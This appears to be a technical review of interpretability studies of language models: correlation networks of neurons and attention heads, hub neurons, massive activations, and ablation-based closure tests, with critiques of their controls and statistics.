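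*Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, doesn't settle the matter. It covers models that take both images and text. The graph network was more accurate than a linear probe in 15 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but both probes used the correlations. For hallucinations, the paper also includes baselines that used only the text. The graph probe was right 79% to 91% of the time, compared with at most 66% for a probe on averaged word vectors and 64% for one on text length. So, at least on that task, the correlations contain information that those simple text features do not.

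The text itself may explain more of the result for perplexity. When Zheng and colleagues ran their probe on checkpoints saved during Pythia's training, it could already predict perplexity to some extent after 8 of the 143,000 steps. They suggest that models first establish an informative network and then build their language ability on it. But Pythia-160M had learned almost nothing by step 8. Its perplexity was still about 43,000, and guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 50,000. A nearly random network still gives different vectors to different tokens, so its correlations depend on which words a text contains and how often they repeat. A probe on word frequencies alone would show how much of the result this explains.

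Zheng and colleagues call these networks "topology", which is also a little misleading. The word suggests the shape of a network regardless of which node is which, but the probe learns a separate vector for each coordinate, so it can use information about which particular coordinates are linked. The simplest measures of shape, the overall density of links and their distribution over nodes, showed no clear relation to perplexity. In the 2025 version, Zheng and colleagues left open whether the networks are modular or small-world, properties that *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* reports for networks of learned features.

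They also argue that different models develop similar networks. They trained a pair of probes, one per model, to give matching outputs for the same text, and measured how often the right match ranked above a wrong one (chance is 50%). Models from different families scored 87% to 92%, and copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds scored about 94%. But each probe learned its own vectors, so the matching could succeed because both sets of correlations reveal what the text is about, even if the two networks have quite different structures.

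### Hubs and the "default network"

A coordinate's degree is the total strength of its links, ignoring their signs:

$$d_i=\sum_j |a_{ij}|$$

Hubs are the coordinates with the highest degrees. Zheng and colleagues found that nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs recurred in every text. They call this stable core a default network, after the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that are active together when a person is resting. They also averaged Qwen2.5-0.5B's correlation matrices separately for each of ten academic subjects, and every pair of averages correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering were the most alike, and law was less similar to them.

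Removing the hubs greatly harms model performance. In GPT-2, zeroing high-degree coordinates raised perplexity by up to 263 times. In five sizes of Qwen2.5, zeroing the top 1% in a middle layer reduced accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, by 45.4% to 69.8%, while zeroing a random 1% reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

These percentages are probably relative to the intact score. A relative drop of 45.4% would take a model from 46% to 25%, and one of 69.8% would take a model from 83% to 25%. Starting scores of 46% and 83% are plausible for small and large Qwen models, and 25% is the score expected from guessing. If the drops are relative, all five models probably fell to chance, and some drops were bigger only because those models started with higher scores. The experiment then couldn't show which abilities the hubs support, because no above-chance performance would be left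 to compare.

Removing the units with the largest activations is a better control than removing random units. Zheng and colleagues tried this in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a vision-language model, on a task of counting objects in pictures. Removing either the top 1% of units by activation or the top 1% by degree (the hubs) cut accuracy far below the random control, and removing the hubs cut it most. In two other vision-language models, He and colleagues found the same order of effects. They also found that hubs recur from sample to sample more than the units with the largest activations do. Degree therefore adds information beyond activation size, but activation size may still explain much of the gap between hubs and random units.

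Zheng and colleagues also looked for specialised units by fixing single coordinates of Qwen2.5-0.5B at values from −2 to 2. Fixing coordinate 894 in layer 12 changed 3.57 times as many answers to science and mathematics questions as to social science questions. They call it a "STEM neuron" and describe the finding as preliminary. They picked it from a sweep over many coordinates, some of which would show a lopsided effect by chance. A small model's mathematics answers are also likely to have lower confidence, so any disturbance could flip more of them.

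### Massive activations

Researchers had known for years that a few residual coordinates have extreme values and that models break when these are removed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) traces these "outlier" or "rogue" dimensions to work from 2021. The hubs may be these coordinates or others that vary with them.

The most relevant study is *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They call a value massive if it is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the largest value is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Massive values occur in only two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, whatever the text.

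Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these values in the layer where they first appear and measured average accuracy on five tasks:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four numbers reduced the 7B model's accuracy to the level of guessing, about 40% on these tasks, but replacing them with constants did no harm. The model depends on these values, even though they carry no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

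Zeroing probably does damage by changing where attention goes. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero even when no token has useful information for that head. Most of the attention then goes to tokens with massive activations, a pattern known as an attention sink. Without the massive values, it would go to other tokens and mix irrelevant information into the stream.

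A value that spikes at one token can also create hubs. Suppose two coordinates are unrelated and have mean 0 on every token except the first, where each is $k$ times its usual standard deviation. Over a text of $T$ tokens, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{k^2}{T+k^2}$$

For $k$ = 50 and $T$ = 256, this correlation is 2,500/2,756, or 0.91. Even with 1,024 tokens it is 0.71. All the coordinates that spike at the first token will therefore be strongly linked to one another in every text and have high degrees. This is an extreme case of the common-input confound, since the links come from a single token. Zheng and colleagues include the first token in their correlation formula.

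Only a few coordinates count as massive, far fewer than the 40 or so recurring hubs, but smaller spikes can also produce links. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations make the whole hidden vector nearly constant at the tokens where they occur. Many ordinary coordinates may then also have unusual values at those tokens, and these values would be the same in every text.

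This explains the hubs better in some models than in others. In GPT-2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token, which fits the calculation above. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found them at every token in Pythia and Qwen2.5. A coordinate that is equally large at every token gains no links from its size, because the Pearson correlation subtracts the mean. But the values in Qwen2.5 seem to vary. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also found that in models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance there, and constant values would add no variance.

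The ablation results also look similar. Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M, or 0.8% of its coordinates. Next-token prediction accuracy fell from 41.21% to 21.09%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 40.55%. They chose the six by size, without computing any correlations, and got the same contrast that Zheng and colleagues found for hubs.

The follow-up on vision-language models contains a similar hint. He and colleagues scaled a single hub up or down in one model and five hubs in another, and even small changes hurt performance. They take this as a sign that hubs work within a narrow range. But they did not check whether their hubs were known outliers. If a hub's normal value is in the thousands, a change of a few per cent is larger than the values most other coordinates reach.

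Researchers still disagree about why massive activations form. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that they make a model's output less sensitive to small changes in the input. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes them as regulators that absorb the pressure attention sinks put on the gradients during training. Massive activations are hard to remove by redesigning the residual stream. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate, protected channel for their answer formed the same kind of outlier inside that channel. Massive activations can explain the hubs even if these accounts are wrong, because it is enough that the values sit in fixed coordinates and that the model fails without them.

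Another kind of outlier, coordinates that are large at many tokens, could produce hubs with a more ordinary function. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 these coordinates don't overlap with the massive ones. Earlier work found that the size of outlier dimensions correlates with how often a token occurred in training, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that last-layer outliers favour very common words such as "the" and "and". A coordinate that tracks word frequency would vary along with many others on any text, and removing it would hurt every task. Such a hub would carry real information, but it would hardly be a network that coordinates the model's work.

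### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to repeat the hub ablation, setting each hub neuron to its average activation instead of zero. MMLU accuracy should barely change, as in Llama 2, if the hubs matter because they hold constant values, but it should still collapse if they matter because their values respond to the text. The test would need separate averages for the first token, delimiters and ordinary tokens, because a single average over the whole text would flatten the spike at the first token and break the model for the same reason that zeroing does.

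A simpler test, which needs no ablation, is to leave out the first token and any other token with massive values, recompute the correlations, and see whether the same hubs appear. Using rank correlations instead of removing tokens would have nearly the same effect, since one extreme token among hundreds barely changes a rank correlation. If most of the recurring hubs disappeared, the default network would largely be a product of a few tokens.

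Another useful test would be to zero the hubs that are not known outlier coordinates, and compare the damage with that from zeroing a control group matched for size and variability. If zeroing the hubs did much more damage, that would be evidence that a coordinate's links matter in their own right.

Finally, one could look for hubs in models that have no massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained such models by giving the attention heads explicit bias terms, which removed the need for massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* describes a change to the training gradients that suppresses most massive activations while keeping the attention sinks. If a default network still appeared in these models, and the models still failed when it was removed, massive activations could not be the explanation.

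## Correlation networks of attention heads

Unlike a network of residual coordinates, a network of attention heads built from the length of each head's output does not depend on the choice of axes for the residual stream, because rotating the axes leaves every length unchanged. In 2026, Li and colleagues built these attention-head networks for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the results with other researchers' earlier findings about the models.

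### A weak control for shared input

Li and colleagues computed two versions of each network, one from plain correlations and one from partial correlations that control for the length of the residual stream. They prefer the second version.

But Li and colleagues corrected for the length of the stream before the first layer, where it contains only a vector for the token and, in GPT-2, a vector for its position. A head in layer 8 (counting from 0) reads a stream to which eight layers have added, and the starting length carries little information about those additions. After the correction, they still found strong correlations within layers, which they attribute to the shared stream. The length of the stream at each head's own layer would be a better control.

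### Heads that share keys and values

The first check relies on the fact that attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B share some of their weights. An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at that token and each earlier one. It averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query, and multiplies the result by a matrix of output weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of four heads shares one set of key and value weights, while each head has its own query and output weights. Before collecting any data, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would have more similar activity than heads in different groups.

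As predicted, heads in the same group were more strongly correlated. Over about 50,000 tokens, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for other heads in the same layer. Heads in the same group also tended to be in the same Louvain community. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads shared a community, compared with 68.5% when Li and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer. The difference is small, 3.2 heads out of four instead of 2.7, but none of 10,000 shuffles produced an average as high as 79.5%.

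The shuffle kept every head in its layer, so layer position can't explain this result, but shared input can. When two heads in a group attend to the same token, they receive the same value vector, so their outputs may grow and shrink together even if they process it differently. The same pattern might appear in a Llama model with random weights, but Li and colleagues ran their random-weight control only on GPT-2. The Llama check shows that correlations can detect shared weights, but not that they can detect shared function.

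### The indirect-object circuit

To check function, Li and colleagues used one of the best-known circuits in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, and the model gave it a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

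To find the heads responsible, they replaced one head's output along a chosen path with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the right name's lead shrank. They first looked for heads that directly affect the answer, then for heads that affect those, and so on backwards through the model. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Layers | What they do |
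|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | Attend from the second "Tom" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | Copy information about a token to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Detect the repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Attend to the remaining name and make it more likely as the answer |
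| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Attend to a name and make it less likely |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

These 26 heads preserved 87% of the right name's lead when all other heads were fixed at their average values. The account is still incomplete, because Wang and colleagues found that removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

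Li and colleagues compared the communities in GPT-2 with these seven classes. Plain correlation gave a normalised mutual information (NMI) of 0.41 and a purity of 0.85. After the correction, the scores were 0.37 and 0.81. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights scored 0.05 and 0.70, but this comparison exaggerates the NMI result, because the random model has different communities and therefore a different chance level. The shuffled labels are a fairer baseline. They averaged about 0.17 for NMI and 0.66 for purity, and the real scores were higher, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006.

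Because the signal discards direction, it also can't, even in principle, distinguish name movers from negative name movers. Both attend to names, but they have opposite effects on the answer.

### Could layer position explain the match?

The label shuffle moves labels between layers, so a grouping based only on depth could also outperform the shuffled labels. This matters because each class occupies only a few layers, and heads in the same layer tend to correlate.

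Li and colleagues didn't test this, but the positions of the 26 heads allow a rough check. The table compares their communities with two groupings based only on layer numbers. The shuffled scores for the layer groupings are averages over all possible assignments of the labels.

| Grouping | NMI | NMI, labels shuffled | Purity | Purity, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, plain correlation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
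| Communities, corrected correlation | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Two groups: layers 0–5 and 6–11 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Three groups: layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Both layer groupings match the circuit better than the communities do, without using any activity data. They also have higher NMI after subtracting the shuffled score. This doesn't prove that the communities follow depth, since the communities could match the circuit for other reasons. But a match of this size is not evidence that correlations reveal anything about a head's function beyond its rough position in the model.

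This circuit is poorly suited to the obvious remedy, which is to shuffle labels only within layers. In layers 0 to 8, no layer contains labelled heads from more than one class, so shuffling changes nothing. Only the 13 heads in layers 9 to 11 can swap labels, in 540 distinct ways, and most of these heads are name movers or their backups, which have similar functions. A better test would need many labelled heads with different functions in the same layer.

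The labels are also less certain than a score against them suggests. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a previous-token head. On 150 texts from the Pile, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A label that fits a head on one task may therefore not describe its behaviour on general text, the kind of text Li and colleagues used for their recordings.

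### Which resolution did they use?

Taken literally, Li and colleagues' rule of keeping the division with the largest modularity always selects the lowest resolution parameter they tried, $\gamma = 0.5$. The proof takes two lines. For a fixed division $P$, let $I_P$ be the share of link strength inside communities and $S_P$ the sum of the squared strength shares $(K_c/T)^2$. If $P$ is the best division at $\gamma_2$, and $\gamma_1$ is smaller than $\gamma_2$, then

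$$Q_P(\gamma)=I_P-\gamma S_P,\qquad S_P>0$$

$$\max Q(\gamma_1)\;\ge\;Q_P(\gamma_1)\;=\;Q_P(\gamma_2)+(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)S_P\;>\;\max Q(\gamma_2)$$

The formula therefore implies that the best score is always higher at the lower setting. Li and colleagues don't report which $\gamma$ they selected or how many communities they found.

Their published scores suggest they didn't apply the rule literally. Putting all heads in one community gives $Q = 1-\gamma$, or 0.5 at the lowest setting of $\gamma$, so the winning score should be at least 0.5. But they report 0.176 for the trained GPT-2 and 0.008 for the random one. They probably calculated these scores at $\gamma = 1$, where a single community scores 0. If they also used $\gamma = 1$ to choose between the divisions, the choice was sound.

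The division may instead have been selected at resolution 0.5 and rescored at 1, but this fits the numbers less well. To score higher than a single community at 0.5 and still have a modularity of 0.176 at 1, a division must have one community with more than three-quarters of the total strength. If the labelled heads were spread the same way, purity with shuffled labels would be about 0.8 instead of 0.66.

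The division still seems coarse. Its shuffled NMI of 0.17 lies between the values for two and three layer groups, so the 26 labelled heads probably fall mainly into two or three communities, which is too few to separate seven classes.

### Structural connectivity

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the weights allow an earlier head, A, to influence a later one, B. A's output can affect B's queries, its keys or its values. Each head has two combined matrices: $W_{OV}$ turns what the head reads into what it writes, and $W_{QK}$ determines how well a query at one token matches a key at another. With vectors written as rows, the three measures are

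$$SC_Q=\lVert W_{OV}^{A}W_{QK}^{B}\rVert_F,\qquad SC_K=\lVert W_{OV}^{A}(W_{QK}^{B})^{\top}\rVert_F,\qquad SC_V=\lVert W_{OV}^{A}W_{OV}^{B}\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Li and colleagues add the three measures to get the total structural connectivity of the pair.

In Llama, heads in the same group share key and value weights, so their incoming connections through keys and values are almost identical. Li and colleagues regard the similarity through queries as less trivial, because each head has its own query weights. The average cosine similarity through queries is 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between groups, where 1 means identical patterns. But $W_{QK}$ also contains the shared key weights, so some of this similarity also comes from the sharing.

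A larger problem is that these measures depend on the size of the weights as well as on how well the two heads match. Suppose heads A and B each have a combined matrix of norm 10, and their directions match no better than chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the product has a norm of about 10 × 10 × 0.036 = 3.6. A pair with norms of 2 and a much better match, 0.5 instead of 0.036, gets only 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.

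Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that in GPT-2 Small the norm of $W_{QK}$ is large in the first layer and falls with depth, while the norm of $W_{OV}$ gradually rises. Differences in structural connectivity between pairs of heads may therefore partly reflect which layers the heads are in.

### Does activity follow the wiring?

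Neuroscientists often compare the brain's wiring with its correlated activity. Li and colleagues do the same with $\kappa$, the correlation between structural and functional connectivity over all pairs of heads in different layers. A value near 1 would mean that activity closely follows the wiring, and 0 that there is no linear relation. They calculated it for all pairs and for the early, middle and late thirds of each model:

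| Model | All pairs | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −0.07 |

The relation is weak. Structural connectivity accounts for only 16% of the variation in functional connectivity at the highest value, 0.40, and 4% at 0.20. Li and colleagues give no shuffled baseline for $\kappa$. Shuffling heads within each layer would show how much of $\kappa$ comes from depth alone, since both weight norms and activity vary by layer.

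They emphasise that the profiles of GPT-2 and Pythia differ, although the models have the same number of layers and heads and the same width. GPT-2 has its highest values in the middle and late layers, while Pythia has its highest in the early layers. They conclude that the networks reflect what each model learned as well as its architecture. The random-weight control supports this for GPT-2, but the comparison between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the models represent position differently and Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs them one after the other.

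The input to Pythia may also have been wrong. Li and colleagues tokenized the corpus with the GPT-2 tokenizer and describe the input to Pythia as identical. Pythia uses a different tokenizer, so if they reused the GPT-2 token IDs, Pythia received gibberish. Even if they retokenized the text, a single copy of each model can't show how much $\kappa$ varies between training runs. Comparing copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds would provide that baseline.

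### How well do composition scores work?

One way to remove the effect of weight size is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021. It divides the norm of the product by the norms of the two matrices:

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix one head uses to write, and $R$ is the matrix a later head uses to read. Vectors are now columns. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

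Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that this still isn't enough. A head in GPT-2 Small can read and write along 64 independent directions, and the score gives more weight to those where the head's matrices are strongest. Two heads can score highly because one or two strong directions match, even if the others have little in common. The score can also change substantially when researchers simplify the weights without changing the model's output.

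Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the strength of each direction. It finds the closest pair of directions in the two heads' subspaces, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of the 64 angles:

$$PK=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The result is 64 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random subspaces in 768 dimensions score about 5.3 on average.

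The two measures rank pairs of heads similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19, so a network of only the strongest links will depend heavily on the choice of measure.

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each score and checked how early heads with known roles in the indirect-object task appeared in the rankings. They had labeled more previous-token and induction heads, bringing the total to 36 labeled heads out of 144. The projection kernel had an average precision of 0.395. The composition score had 0.265, barely above the roughly 0.25 expected from a random ranking. The projection kernel also did better than the composition score in two other models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

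Depth complicates this comparison too. The strongest composition scores often involve unlabelled heads in early layers, whereas many of the labelled heads are in later ones. The projection kernel may do better partly because its strongest links fall in the layers that contain labelled heads. It also does poorly at finding two heads of the same class. When Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs by how similar their weights of the same type were, its average precision was only 0.047, compared with 0.013 for the composition score.

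### The communication map

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead keeps the strength of each direction, because strong directions carry more of the signal. Wang uses the composition score, calling it the "coupling coefficient", but chooses links more carefully.

For randomly oriented matrices, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. But this is too low a bar for a trained model. In GPT-2 Small, 47% of the possible links between heads are at least two standard deviations above it. Wang therefore compares each link with others that use the same route (queries, keys or values) and cross the same number of layers:

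$$z=\frac{C-\mathrm{median}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. Unlike the standard deviation, it is hardly affected by a few extreme values. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation for a Gaussian distribution. Wang then sets the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the selected links should be false positives, which leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible links. The method assumes that most pairs have no special connection, so "false positive" here means a link that is not unusual for its kind.

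To find communities, Wang links two heads if at least one of the three routes between them passes the threshold, and weights each link by the number of routes that pass. The largest connected part of this network has 133 heads and 717 links. At $\gamma = 1$, the Louvain algorithm divides it into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads.

The modularity is 0.283, higher than Li and colleagues' 0.176, but the two scores aren't comparable. Sparse networks can reach high modularity by chance. For random networks with 133 nodes and 717 links of equal strength, standard approximations give a highest modularity of very roughly 0.25 to 0.28, so the score alone is weak evidence that the map has real communities. Randomly rewired copies of the map would give a more exact baseline, because they could preserve the strength of each head's links.

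The stability of the communities is better evidence. The Louvain algorithm visits nodes in random order, so different random seeds can give different answers. Of ten runs with different seeds, nine found five communities and one found six. The adjusted Rand index between the first division and each of the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. In a random network, many different divisions tend to score almost equally well, so one would expect less agreement. Li and colleagues used only one seed, so it isn't clear how much their match with the indirect-object circuit would change with another.

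Stability across seeds shows only that the algorithm finds similar communities each time it runs on the same network. The communities might still change with a different threshold or with the projection kernel, and they might not correspond to functions.

To examine function, Wang looked at five induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what came next. All five were in the same community in every run. Random assignment with the same community sizes would put them together about once in 440 divisions. Depth is a less likely explanation here than for the correlation network, because every community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. But that spread is partly a result of how the map was built, since it has no links between heads in the same layer. The five heads also share a strong connection from the same previous-token head, which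 would help to put them in the same community.

The community has 30 heads, including two of the three name movers, so it isn't a pure induction group. Removing it almost eliminates the model's ability to repeat text, which is more direct evidence of its function than the list of heads in it.

The map shows possible communication, whether or not the model uses it, but its strongest links between MLP neurons do coincide with correlated activity. Wang found 2,066 neuron pairs in GPT-2 Small in which the direction one neuron writes and the direction a later neuron reads have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 in absolute value. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between the activations of these pairs was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Because $\kappa$ weights every pair of heads equally, it may understate how closely activity follows the wiring for exceptionally strong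 links.

Li and colleagues and Wang both divided the attention heads of GPT-2 Small into communities, so the adjusted Rand index could compare their groupings directly. Layer position could not easily explain close agreement, because correlations are strong within layers, while the map has no links between heads in the same layer.

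## Removing groups of attention heads to test them

Removing a group of attention heads tests whether the group does anything, which can't be established just by two methods finding the same group. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clustered heads by their activity, removed one of the clusters, and compared the damage with the damage from removing random heads. Xu calls this a closure test and ran it on three models: Pythia 1B, with 128 heads, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, with 256 each.

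The tests used two sets of 2,000 texts. The synthetic texts consist of random tokens in which a pair, A B, appears once and A appears again at the end. The correct next token is B, so this is a task for induction heads. For the natural texts, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) had selected positions where the next token already appears earlier in the text, so in both sets a model can predict the next token by copying an earlier one.

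### From attention weights to couplings

The activity signal is a head's largest attention weight at the position where the model makes its prediction. It is near 1 if the head attends to a single token and near 0 if it spreads its attention over many. Xu chose it because it doesn't require assuming which token the head should attend to. But it doesn't measure how much the head adds to the residual stream. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token, as in an attention sink, has a high signal even if it adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues instead used the length of the head's output, which would be small in that case.

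Xu then converted each signal to +1 if it was above that head's median and −1 if it was below. Every head is therefore "on" for half of the texts, so differences in how often heads are active can't create links.

The next step comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, who used it to group learned features. They fitted a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For heads, it gives every pattern of on and off states $s$ a probability:

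$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ adjusts how often head $i$ is on. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if heads $i$ and $j$ tend to be in the same state when all the other heads are held fixed, and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. Calculating these probabilities exactly would mean adding up $2^{256}$ patterns for OLMo, so Xu fitted the model one head at a time, using

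$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1\mid\text{others})}{P(s_i=-1\mid\text{others})}=2h_i+2\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j$$

A logistic regression predicts each head's state from the states of all the others. Half of each coefficient estimates the coupling between two heads. Each pair gets two estimates, one from each head's regression, and Xu averaged them.

Two heads can be strongly correlated and still have a coupling of zero. Suppose the coupling is 1 between heads A and B and between B and C, but zero between A and C, and all fields are zero. The correlation between A and B is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the correlation between A and C is 0.76², or 0.58. A correlation network would link A and C, but the Ising model would not, because B accounts for their agreement. Couplings are thus the counterpart, for on/off variables, of the stricter kind of partial correlation.

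However, the model can control only for variables in its data. If B were an MLP neuron or a property of the text, a model fitted to A and C alone would give them a coupling of 0.66. The common-input confound remains whenever the shared signal isn't one of the heads.

The couplings are also noisy. For each head in OLMo, the regression estimates 255 couplings from 2,000 texts, with very little regularisation to keep them small. In the Pythia and OLMo models, mutual information between pairs of heads, which doesn't hold the other heads fixed, matched known head types about twice as well as the couplings did. The Ising model may therefore have added more noise than it removed.

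### How labels helped choose the groups

Xu divided the heads by spectral clustering. This method gives each head a few coordinates, calculated from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the network, so that strongly linked heads lie close together. It then divides these points into $k$ clusters. Xu used only the size of each coupling, not its sign, so two heads that are usually in opposite states can end up in the same cluster.

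Xu tried five values of $k$ from 4 to 12 and kept the one whose clusters best matched existing labels for the heads, as measured by the adjusted Rand index. For Pythia and OLMo, the best scores were between 0.18 and 0.35. The labels describe attention patterns, such as attending to the first token, the previous token or the current token ("self"). A head gets a label if it attends to the relevant target at least 30 times as much as it would if it attended to all tokens equally.

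The labels then helped to pick the cluster to remove. Xu scored each cluster by multiplying three numbers:

- its purity, here the share of its labelled heads that have its most common label
- its isolation, the average coupling strength inside it divided by the average between it and other heads
- a factor for its size

The clustering doesn't use the labels, but the choice of which group to remove does, so the full procedure isn't unsupervised. Choosing by label favours groups with recognisable attention patterns, while the random controls can contain any heads. This doesn't guarantee that removing the chosen group will cause damage. The purity score can also be based on very few labelled heads. Only one of the nine heads chosen for Pythia on natural text had a label, so the purity was automatically 100%.

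The size rules were not strict either. Xu gives an upper limit of 12 heads for Pythia, but one Pythia group has 25. Xu based the target sizes on the cleanest-looking group in the study rather than fixing them in advance. Xu also found and tested the groups on the same texts, so the study doesn't show whether the results hold for new texts.

### The five tests

To remove a group, Xu set its heads' outputs to zero. There were three measures of the damage: the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token), the accuracy, and the target logit, which is the raw score the model gives the correct token before converting its scores to probabilities. For comparison, Xu removed five random groups of the same size. The z-score for each measure is

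$$z=\frac{\Delta_{\text{group}}-\text{average }\Delta_{\text{random}}}{\text{standard deviation of }\Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the intact model. A group passes if the loss rises, accuracy and target logit fall, at least one z-score is beyond about 1.8, and no more than one of the five random groups raises the loss as much.

| Model and texts | Heads removed | Loss | Accuracy | Target logit | Xu's verdict |
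|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 (1.8σ) | 1.0% to 0.25% (−2.0σ) | −1.57 (−2.7σ) | Pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 (2.1σ) | not given (−1.2σ) | −0.64 (−2.1σ) | Weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 (36.4σ) | 27.8% to 10.4% (−50.6σ) | −4.88 (−50.9σ) | Pass |
| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 (2.0σ) | 27.9% to 21.1% (−9.9σ) | −3.00 (−52.5σ) | Pass |
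| OLMoE, natural, one cluster of texts | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 (−5.6σ) | down 1.7 points (−0.2σ) | −1.52 (−3.0σ) | Fail |

OLMo's score of 36.4σ is so high because the five random groups all changed the loss by nearly the same amount, an average of −0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.043, and the z-score divides by that standard deviation. The effect itself was not unusually large, since removing the group raised the loss by 1.44, compared with 1.85 in the synthetic test. With the standard deviation from OLMo's synthetic test, 0.69, the same result would score only 2.3σ. Xu makes the same point about the tight controls.

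Five controls are also too few to estimate the spread reliably. The true standard deviation could easily be twice the measured one. A group chosen at random would do more damage than all five controls one time in six. If the effects of random groups are Gaussian, it would exceed 1.8σ on any one measure about one time in ten. This matters most for the two synthetic tests, where no score exceeds 2.7σ.

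Removing different random groups can also have very different effects. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed nine random groups of heads from Pythia 1B, one at a time, and tested the model on the synthetic task. The intact model's accuracy was 4%. Removing one of the groups raised it to 36%, while removing each of the other eight gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%. Xu could not find a consistent reason for the increase.

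### Were the controls from the same layers?

Controls should come from the same layers as the group, because some layers matter much more than others. Xu did this in both synthetic tests. But in Pythia, the group's seven layers have 56 heads, and excluding the 25 in the group leaves 31. Each control took 25 of those 31, so any two controls shared at least 19 heads. The five controls overlapped so much that their spread probably understates how much random groups of 25 can differ.

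For the natural texts, Xu describes the controls only as random groups of the same size, and the general procedure draws them from the whole model. Controls drawn this way would differ greatly in layer position from the group removed in OLMo, which lies entirely in the first two layers. On average, about nine of the ten heads in a control would come from later layers.

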